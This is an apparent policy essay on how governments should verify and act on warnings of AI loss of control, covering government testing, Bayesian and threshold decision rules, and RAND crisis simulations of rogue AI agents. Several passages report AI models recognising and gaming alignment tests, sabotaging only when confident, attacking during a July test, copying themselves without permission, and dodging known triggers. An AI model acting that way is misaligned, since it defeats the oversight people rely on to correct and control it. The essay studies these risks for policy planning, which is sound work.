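The shortage of expertise was clear before 2026. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, described AI risk as "a public problem in private hands", since most of the experts work for the companies. Egan and colleagues expected voluntary sharing to weaken as companies had more to lose from openness. They pointed to Google, which promised in 2024 to report publicly on its systems' capabilities but released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full safety evaluation and did not publish one until more than a month later.

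Companies also need the government. Private engineers lack the classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, so Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency since early 2024. Verification works best when each side contributes something the other lacks. It is likely to work worst for loss of control, because the government has no secret expertise to contribute there.

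Secrecy makes it harder to get a second opinion, but it doesn't have to be total. For the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts while a larger group read versions with sensitive details removed. Officials could use the same arrangement to let outside scientists check a classified warning.

Commercial interest affects what companies disclose and how they describe it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, before their share sales, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Officials can give more weight to a company's statement when the company spends money acting on it. After the cryptographic discovery, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI brought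 forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that suggests they believe what they said.

The most serious obstacle is that some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The newer Claude models in the UK AISI study attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were safer or better at recognising tests.

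### What government testers can do

UK AISI can test models before release and turn off developers' misuse filters. In this investigation, it could also read the models' full written reasoning. It can build its own simulated environments and compare different companies' models in them, which no single developer is well placed to do. But it depends on companies for access and for any knowledge of how they trained a model. In separate work on whether models sabotage safety research, UK AISI acknowledged that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success.

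Testing has risks of its own. The July incident happened because a government body gave powerful models internet access and removed their filters. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Tighter controls make tests safer but less realistic, and so presumably easier for a model to recognise.

CAISI, the US testing centre, also examines models before release, on a much smaller budget. Egan and colleagues wanted the government to make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, fund it properly, and prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed.

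The new testing agreements of 2026 have not solved the problem. Respondents to the IST survey, which closed in July, still complained that there was too little investment in testing and no reliable way to measure what the best models can do. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the survey report's conclusion that the government is "left to take capability claims on faith rather than measurement". But the cryptography case shows that the government can check some of these claims when it has the right specialists.

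### How much should a test result change an official's mind?

Even a fairly good test can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose officials initially believe that 2 percent of models like the one in a warning are dangerous, meaning they would resist correction if they could, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 9,800 safe. The test would flag 160 of the dangerous ones (80 percent of 200) and 980 of the safe ones (10 percent of 9,800). The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 160 out of 1,140, or about 14 percent. That is seven times the 2 percent chance before the test, but the alarm is still probably false because safe models are so much more common.

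If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 57 percent. The second test would flag 128 of the 160 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe models that the first test flagged, so 128 of the 226 models flagged by both tests would be dangerous.

A clean result on the first test would also be informative. The test would miss 40 dangerous models and clear 8,820 safe ones, so a cleared model would have about a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 2 percent before the test. But if dangerous models usually recognised the test and behaved well, it might catch only 15 percent of them. It would then clear 170 dangerous models along with the 8,820 safe ones, and an official would learn almost nothing from a pass, because the chance that the model was dangerous would fall only from 2 percent to 1.9 percent.

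In reality, nobody knows these rates for loss of control. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a collection of models that they already knew to be dangerous. They can train models to misbehave on purpose and practise on those, but a model that became dangerous by accident might be harder to catch. The starting figure of 2 percent is also a judgement, and someone who began at 20 percent would be at 67 percent after a single positive result. Officials should therefore ask testers how often the test misses a dangerous model as well as how often it raises a false alarm. (What to do at 14 or 57 percent is a different question, since it depends on the cost of each mistake.)

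### When agreement adds nothing

The increase from 14 to 57 percent depends on the second test being independent. If it isn't, it may repeat the first test's mistakes. If the second opinion came from an expert who read the same log and always reached the same conclusion as the first test, all 160 dangerous models and all 980 safe ones would fail twice, and the chance would stay at 14 percent. If the expert caught 80 percent of the dangerous models, as before, but repeated half of the first test's false alarms, the chance would rise only to about 21 percent.

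The error grows as more people agree. Officials who treated three such experts as independent would estimate a probability of 91 percent when the evidence justified 14 percent. Officials could easily make this mistake in a crisis. A company might brief the intelligence services, an allied government and several eminent professors, who then all tell the president that they are worried. If they all relied on the same logs, selected by the company, the president has only one piece of evidence.

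In the real cases, some confirmations were more clearly independent than others. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic flaws separately, which is good evidence that the flaws are real. The British confirmation is harder to assess because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It was a real check if British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, but it added little if they relied on an American assessment.

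UK AISI and Anthropic also published separate analyses of the July incident, and METR is reviewing it. Several teams are less likely than one to misread a transcript, but they are all working from the same transcripts, so their agreement can't show whether the behaviour was a product of that unusual exercise. The 100 new scenarios were better evidence on that because they produced new data. They were not fully independent of the industry, though, since UK AISI used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results.

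Officials would therefore benefit most from asking what each expert examined that the others didn't. They would learn more from a second test using a different method than from a dozen more opinions about the first test.

### A standing early-warning council

Such checks would be hard to organise for the first time during an emergency. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that the government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would write a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers, with the evidence for and against each, and send it to one White House official with the authority to order more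 tests or call an emergency meeting.

The proposal wouldn't need a new agency or a new law, and CISA has already persuaded rival companies to share information about cyberattacks. Officials who had seen a year of minor incidents would also be better able to judge whether a new one was unusual.

The council's main weakness is that the companies would help assess evidence about their own products. After a few months of weekly meetings, the members might also come to share the same assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Easterly wants them to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals is, to guard against the complacency she thinks preceded the attacks of September 2001. But asking this every week could also produce a lot of false alarms. The council would probably work better if CAISI or outside scientists could order their own tests before it reached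 a conclusion. Egan and colleagues prefer a working group of government agencies, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council. This group would be more independent of the companies but would know less.

A council could also help with forecasts, although it couldn't verify them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that governments track indicators of where AI is heading, including how far AI is automating its own research. It also advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course. If scientists warn that AI will soon improve itself without human help, officials could ask them what they expect to see within three months and record the answer. A correct short-term prediction wouldn't prove that a catastrophe was coming,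 but repeated failures would be a good reason to trust the forecaster less.

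## When should a government act on a warning it cannot verify?

A government can be right to act on a warning that is probably false if acting costs little and could prevent a very large loss. Weather forecasters have reasoned this way for decades. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain et al., 2021) traces the idea to a 1952 paper by Thompson, who advised people to protect themselves whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. In 1976 Murphy extended the rule to protection that prevents only part of the loss, which is more realistic for AI.

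### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a warning is true, and L the loss if it is true and the government does nothing. A measure costs C whether or not the warning is true, and prevents a share r of L.

If the government does nothing, it loses p × L on average. If it acts, it pays C and still loses p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is therefore better when p × r × L is greater than C, so the lowest probability that justifies the measure is:

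p* = C / (r × L)

This example uses invented units and sets L at 20,000. As worked out earlier, a model that fails one test has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model that also fails a second, independent test has a 57 percent chance. The net gain is the average loss averted minus the cost.

| Measure | C | r | p* | Net gain at 14% | Net gain at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 1,380 | 5,680 |
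| Shut down a vast network | 500 | 0.1 | 25% | −220 | 640 |

If the warning has a 14 percent chance of being true, only the suspension is justified. An official should order it even though such warnings will turn out to be false about six times in seven.

At 57 percent both measures pass, but the suspension gains almost nine times as much. Adding the shutdown would achieve very little. If it averted a tenth of the loss remaining after the suspension, it would save 570 units on average and cost 500, and the inputs are much too rough to justify closing a network for a difference of 70. The shutdown makes sense only if milder measures are no longer available, perhaps because copies of the model are already running on computers that nobody can identify.

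In a real crisis nobody would know C, r or L precisely, but officials only need to know which side of the threshold they are on. If they could agree only that the probability was between 1 and 20 percent, the suspension would pass the test throughout that range and the shutdown would fail it. In *We simply do not know*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends a similar method, called break-even analysis, for regulators who can estimate a danger only as a range.

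### When is it worth waiting?

Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose officials think there is a 14 percent chance that the warning is true, and a second test would take a week. If the model failed the test, the probability would rise to 57 percent, and if it passed, the probability would fall to about 3.5 percent. Both figures are far above the 0.2 percent threshold for suspension, so officials should suspend the model now and run the test afterwards. If the model spread during that week, so that suspending it averted only 40 percent of the loss instead of half, the delay would add 280 units to the expected loss, which is 14 times the loss caused by the suspension itself.

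The test is worth having for the shutdown decision because its two possible results fall on either side of the 25 percent threshold. Ordering the shutdown at once loses 220 units on average. Waiting and ordering it only if the model fails again gains about 125, provided the delay doesn't make the shutdown less effective.

Irreversible harm is usually a reason to act early, since governments couldn't correct the mistake of waiting after a permanent loss of control. But some responses, such as an attack on another country's data centre, are irreversible too. If a company suspends a model, it loses some revenue and time but can switch the model back on. Officials should therefore count reversibility in a measure's favour, which the simple rule doesn't do.

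The same question comes up in ordinary lawmaking. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that governments should begin with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is dangerously slow if, as he predicts, powerful AI is only one or two years away. The objection is fair if his prediction is right, but if powerful AI is further off, collecting evidence first looks much more sensible.

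### Can anyone supply the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. A forecaster can usually justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or a reliable theory, but neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

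A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging a warning of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives an answer below 1 percent. With one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. A good record on elections therefore can't show whether someone's 1 percent for an AI catastrophe should be one in a million.

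They also argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess is not enough. This argument is most persuasive for long-lasting restrictions that burden particular groups, such as a ban on releasing open models.

Their criticism is aimed at forecasts of extinction in general. A warning about a particular model comes with logs and test results, which can bring people who start with different estimates closer together. A sceptic might initially give one chance in 10,000 that the model is dangerous, instead of the 2 percent in the earlier example. After one failed test, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 0.08 percent, still too low for them to support suspending the model. After a second, it would reach about 0.64 percent, and the sceptic would agree to a suspension. The two officials' initial estimates differed by a factor of 200, and they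 would still disagree about the danger, but both would now support suspending the model.

The rule does fail when L has no limit. Some people count everyone who might have been born as part of the loss from extinction. If that made L a thousand times larger, the shutdown's threshold would fall from 25 percent to 0.025 percent, and a large enough L could justify any response. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

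Such reasoning can also be used to argue against acting. A network shutdown might have a minute chance of starting a war, or of disabling the systems people would need to fight a rogue AI. When both choices carry a tiny chance of unlimited loss, the formula provides no way to choose between them. Officials should probably insist on some evidence specific to the warning before they let the size of the worst case influence them.

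### The one percent doctrine

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* quotes him as adding that the question was "not about our analysis, or finding a preponderance of evidence".

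Cheney was partly right, because nobody should wait until a nuclear plot is more likely than not before acting on it. *Who's Counting*, an ABC News column critical of his doctrine, points out that action can be justified even below 1 percent. The threshold rule would likewise suspend a model at 0.2 percent.

The doctrine's mistake is to treat a 1 percent probability as a certainty. If the true probability is 1 percent, the network shutdown in the example loses 480 units on average, but officials who treat the warning as certain would calculate a gain of 1,500. The doctrine therefore does most damage when officials use it to justify expensive measures. Sunstein rejects it for this reason in a book reviewed by City Journal. Someone might smuggle a nuclear weapon into America on a cargo ship, but closing the borders to prevent it could cause thousands of deaths by making the world poorer.

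The doctrine also gives officials less reason to find out whether a threat is real. PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine* describes a struggle between CIA professionals and Cheney's side over how to interpret intelligence. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* argues that the approach leads analysts to conclusions they already held. With AI, officials who already distrusted a company or country might treat any warning about it as confirmed.

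### Precaution and its critics

The threshold rule assumes that officials can at least roughly estimate the probability. Economists distinguish risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they know what could happen but have no basis for a probability. Under uncertainty, some philosophers recommend "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

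Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, maximin tells you to take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks this is good advice when three conditions hold:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about what the safer option gives up.
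3. The riskier option could end in an outcome that people can hardly accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic.

Suspending one model for a few weeks meets these conditions fairly well. A permanent ban on advanced AI doesn't meet the second, because it would give up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. It is unclear whether maximin favours attacking a foreign data centre, since the worst outcome of the attack might be nuclear war.

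Critics say that maximin is trivial when precaution requires almost no sacrifice and reckless when it requires a lot. Sunstein takes the second charge seriously, because a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could use up its resources eliminating the first few, leaving nothing for serious harms that were 90 percent likely. He also notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which earlier writers used as model cases for precaution, now look badly outdated as examples.

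He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Even if officials can't estimate any probabilities, they can ask how much worse one worst case is than the other and what they would lose by avoiding it. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls AI a prime candidate for a maximin approach. That seems right for requirements such as testing, which leave most of the benefits of AI intact, but much less so for measures that would do great harm themselves.

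### What repeated false alarms cost

A government that suspended a model whenever the probability reached 0.2 percent could be wrong 499 times in 500. The policy would break even, because 500 suspensions would lose 20 units each, or 10,000 in total, which is what the one justified suspension saves. But people would stop listening to warnings long before the 500th.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) showed how false alarms can raise the probability at which a warning is worth issuing. They priced the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour) and the loss at $600 (three sheep), so the boy should have called for help at a 10 percent chance of a wolf, even though nine in ten of his calls could then be false alarms. But the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith therefore assumed that fewer people respond when warnings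 are issued at lower probabilities. In one version of their model, with a loss 100 times the cost of responding and fairly patient listeners, the best threshold rose from 1 percent to about 30 percent.

Officials need not always wait for 30 percent, however. Raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5 percent when dangerous events were rare and listeners very impatient, and those conditions may well apply to warnings about loss of control. Another reason to demand stronger evidence for a network shutdown than for a suspension is that a shutdown might need the patience of millions of people, whereas a suspension needs only one company to comply.

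Officials can also protect their credibility by saying how likely they think the danger is. Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth about tornado warnings, of which about 70 percent are false alarms. Eighty percent of the firms said they would take costly action after an ordinary warning, almost as many as would if a tornado were certain. Only 19 percent of firms said they would if the warning gave a 25 percent chance of a tornado. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a minister who hears only that "there is a warning" may react as if the danger were proven.

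### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A temporary measure can become permanent. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. If the 20 units in the example were the cost of a one-month suspension, a suspension that was never lifted would cost 2,400 units over ten years. The threshold would then rise from 0.2 percent to 24 percent, so the government would need far better evidence to justify the suspension.

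The political harm could be greater. A government that can decide which AI models may run has power over companies and everyone who depends on them, and could use that power against its critics. This worry is reasonable, because in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one judge found that the government had illegally punished the company for its views.

The obvious safeguard is to make the order expire soon. Renewing it would require fresh evidence and approval from someone other than the officials who use the power, such as a court or legislature. Renewal has to be possible because a dangerous model would still be dangerous after the order expired.

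### Should governments assume the worst?

Chorev and Predd, who work on AI at RAND, argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest problems they would cause. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive. They want the government, whether or not its leaders are optimistic about the technology, to prepare now for events that could arrive this decade, or even during the current presidential term.

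Chorev and Predd want officials to plan for the worst and to choose between AI strategies "with humility and caution", which differs from Cheney's doctrine despite the title. Planning costs little compared with almost any loss it might reduce, so the threshold rule justifies it even when the probability of that loss is very low.

The strongest reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be more ordinary. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the same institute, partly explains why. Stopping the spread of dangerous AI relies on a single chokepoint, which can fail, while resilience spreads defences across society. The essay warns that governments that neglect resilience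 will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. On this view, a government that planned around the worst case could weaken defences that would help whether or not it happened.

Assuming the worst also doesn't settle whether a president should slow down or hurry, because there is more than one worst case. Slowing down to keep control of AI could let a rival get a decisive weapon first, as Mitre warned. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) call it tempting but dangerous to rely entirely on a single story about AI, and they set out eight possible worlds. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, they want officials to pick a base case and then test each policy against more dangerous cases.

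The people who write the scenarios may have interests of their own. In October 2026 AI companies were reportedly rehearsing for the day after a major AI-enabled cyberattack, and trying to educate members of Congress about it. In Lawson's view (*The Day After 2*, 2026), they are doing what cybersecurity companies have done for 30 years, which is to tell frightening stories that encourage policies that benefit them. He writes that a 1996 RAND study imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. He still thinks contingency planning is important.

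These replies are good reasons to wait for evidence before carrying out a worst-case plan, but much weaker reasons not to have one.

### Deciding before certainty

A no-regret measure is a step worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis proves right. If hospital computers are failing and nobody knows whether the cause is a rogue AI, a foreign state or a software fault, officials can still preserve the logs where no AI can alter them, disconnect the affected machines and restore clean backups. Some measures are useful even without a crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears, and concludes that governments must develop their tools and plans long before they need them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to the race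 for AGI by proposing to make the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis, which would also make war less likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting AI development, also favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their 2024 essay asked whether those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The main weakness of no-regret measures is that they may do too little in that case. Backups are worth having anyway, but they might avert only a small part of the loss from a capable rogue AI, so officials shouldn't assume that taking every uncontroversial measure is enough.

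A government can agree in advance on triggers for stronger measures, each linking a particular observation to a particular response. For example, if a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission, its developer might have to suspend it within an hour and call the government. Wasil and colleagues similarly want response plans ready for both plausible threats and worst cases. Agreeing early gives people time to debate the thresholds, and a company is less likely to feel singled out by a rule it already knew about. Officials would also find it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

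The triggers for a government's response should be observable events, not estimates of the chance of extinction. Responses that cause little disruption and can be reversed, such as a short suspension, can be automatic. Drastic responses should require a meeting first, because otherwise a hostile state could fake the signal and trick a country into shutting down its own networks.

A capable model that knew about a trigger might stop just short of it, and a real crisis may not resemble anything on the list. Officials might also ignore a trigger once they saw the consequences of acting on it. A threshold that seemed sensible in a planning document could seem much less so if the model belonged to the country's leading AI company and a rival was a few months behind.

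## What did officials choose in simulated AI crises?

When RAND simulated a rogue AI attack on the United States, the players' choices depended mainly on whom they suspected. They wanted to confront China if they thought it was responsible, but wanted its help if they thought an AI was acting alone. A game can't show what a real cabinet would do, but no government has yet faced a large loss of control, so simulations are some of the best public evidence.

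### How RAND's exercises work

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. Some groups play the Principals Committee, while others draw on their own experience. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. They then review their first choices, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

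RAND mainly wants to learn what officials would need in a crisis. Its analysts work from notes of the discussion, looking for the judgements the players disagreed on and the capabilities and plans they wished they already had. They don't publish each group's final advice to the president, so outsiders can see what the players argued about but can't count how many groups chose each option.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

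*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crisis that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

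Of the 50 players across the four groups, seven were current or former principals (people at the most senior level), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the fourth group, of 11 people, consisted entirely of officials. The third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. So when Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted something, they are describing a view that officials and analysts shared.

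The officials were still well suited to the task. They came from the defence, state, Treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. In two of the groups, some senior players took roles they knew from their careers.

### Why the culprit mattered so much

| Suspect | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
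|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | Necessary partner |

The players thought they could not do all of this at once. The United States would find it very hard to mobilise forces against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese officials to work closely with it to secure the world's networks. China would have to believe, wrongly, that the mobilisation wasn't aimed at it.

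However, milder versions of the two policies may be compatible. The same players asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and for a private channel to China about rogue AI. A government could warn a rival not to take advantage of an attack and still exchange technical information with it. The two policies conflict severely once either side starts moving forces.

Officials should consider how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as which explanation is most likely. Suppose that confronting China does 100 units of harm if China is responsible for the cyberattack and 1,000 if a rogue AI is, since the United States would risk a war with the partner it most needs. Cooperating does 300 units of harm if China is responsible, because the attacker gains time and learns about American defences, and 100 if an AI is. With these invented figures, confrontation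 is better only if officials are more than 82 percent sure that China did it. But if China was about to attack Taiwan, wrongly trusting it might do 1,100 units of harm instead of 300, and the threshold would fall to 47 percent. The evidence officials need therefore depends partly on what they think China is planning, which they might know even less about than the cyberattack.

Attribution also involves several questions, and a government could answer one correctly while getting another wrong. Players wanted to know where the AI agents came from or who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Suppose investigators prove that the agents run on a Chinese company's model. This would be an attack by China only if the Chinese government had ordered it. The company might instead have lost control of its model, or criminals might have obtained a copy.

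The model's origin may reveal little about who is responsible, as a recent crime shows. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which someone stole the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The security firm CrowdStrike says that a hacker from China used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data. Investigators who identified only the models would have suspected a Chinese company and an American one, neither of which had ordered the theft.

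Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive measures, even very disruptive ones. But in a separate set of cyber war games, described on the website The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively the less certain they were that a government was responsible. One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". In a real crisis, officials would probably feel both pressures. They would want to take drastic action but have no clear target, which could make emergency measures at home look more attractive than they should.

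### Steps that fit every suspect

Because they couldn't identify the attacker, the players looked for no-regret measures and suggested three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These measures would help against China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and officials could take them without accusing anyone. But officials will regret isolating a data centre if it turns out to be clean and hospitals or banks were relying on it. Better defences and written plans don't have this drawback, so the first and third suggestions fit the label better than the second.

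The measures would limit the damage while investigators worked, but they would also postpone the president's hardest decision, which is how to treat China.

### When the players learned that it was an AI

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and have begun to take control of factories. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals, and the agents don't communicate.

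All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also agreed that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible even with that cooperation.

Players also felt they needed to better understand the AI's motives and psychology, partly so they could communicate with it. Knowing its goal would help them predict what it would do next. But the agents in the story had made no demands, so the players may have been mistakenly thinking of the AI as a foreign enemy.

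In two groups, some players thought civilians might have to help, for example by destroying machines the AI could use. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group settled the argument, but both wanted the government to have its messages to the public ready.

### What the players found missing

| What players wanted | Why they thought they would need it | Groups that raised it |
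|---|---|---|
| Fast analysis of AI models and attacks | To identify the culprit and design countermeasures | All four |
| A way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure | Shutting down everything might be impossible or ruinous | All four |
| A means of attacking a rogue AI | They had no tested method | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | The AI might have damaged systems beyond repair | All four |
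| Plans for international cooperation | Governments could not negotiate from nothing in a week | All four |
| AI systems for cyberdefence | People might be unable to keep up with AI attackers | All four, though not every player |
| Messages for the public | To prevent panic and guide people who wanted to help | Two |
| Secure communications | The AI had probably compromised ordinary networks | One |

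The number of groups that raised a need isn't a good measure of its importance. Every group recommended responses that involved coordinating with companies, allies and the public, but only one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks the groups planned to use. Without secure communications, most of the other plans in the table would fail.

A selective shutdown would take a lot of preparation. The players didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government had any way to switch them off. Their only list of infrastructure to protect was the set of broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security already uses, such as energy and water. Foreign companies had made many of the robots, so American officials would need those companies' help. Some players wanted physical off switches, since a compromised machine might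 not respond to a command sent over the network. Others worried about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. Players also wanted estimates of how much economic and social harm their emergency measures would do, but nobody could provide them.

Players wanted fast analysis but noted that most of the people who understand these models work in the private sector. They also noted that the government would depend on the owners of infected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. Some wanted the government to have its own team, while others wanted a standing arrangement with the AI companies. UK AISI's investigation of the Mythos 5 attack in July 2026 suggests that a government team can do this work, but that team had run the test itself and already had the logs.

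### Two Moonshots: a race to AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a different crisis. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because its model has passed what the company says is a test for AGI.

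This scenario is closer to a scientist's warning than Robot Insurgency is, because nobody has died and the players have to decide whether to believe a technical claim. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, but they disagreed about what to do. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

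Better evidence about the culprit would probably have brought the Robot Insurgency players together, but it is less clear what would have united the players in Two Moonshots. They had the same briefing and still disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were readier to act aggressively and to bypass the government's normal procedures. The players' sense of how much time they had also depended on how each of them defined AGI. A president whose advisers disagreed in this way would learn more by asking each of them what the first country to reach AGI could do with it, and for how long, than by asking them to look at the intelligence again.

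Many players also wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules or access to government data, sometimes including classified data. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to announce that they have reached AGI.

### Viral Uplift and the European games

RAND has published much more about its biological exercise than about Cyber Surprise, another scenario it has run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

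The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They had that choice because people still controlled the AI in this scenario, whereas in the second turn of Robot Insurgency there was nobody to arrest or deter.

Officials in Europe have played a similar game about misuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, organised with UK AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large cyberattacks, and the ministers' government had publicly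 backed and funded its developer. Restricting the model would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

The ministers had no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of how dangerous it was. They also had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety limits that anyone could download. The ministers then lost most of their influence over the problem, because pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the criminals.

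This evidence is useful because every player was a senior official and none of the three countries was the United States. Shamir and colleagues found the same dependence on companies that the American players had complained about. The players suggested, among other remedies, using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get information from developers. Governments would have to do this before a crisis, while the developers still wanted the money.

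### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, they worked through five possible versions of the world in 2030 and asked what governments should do about each, rather than role-playing a crisis.

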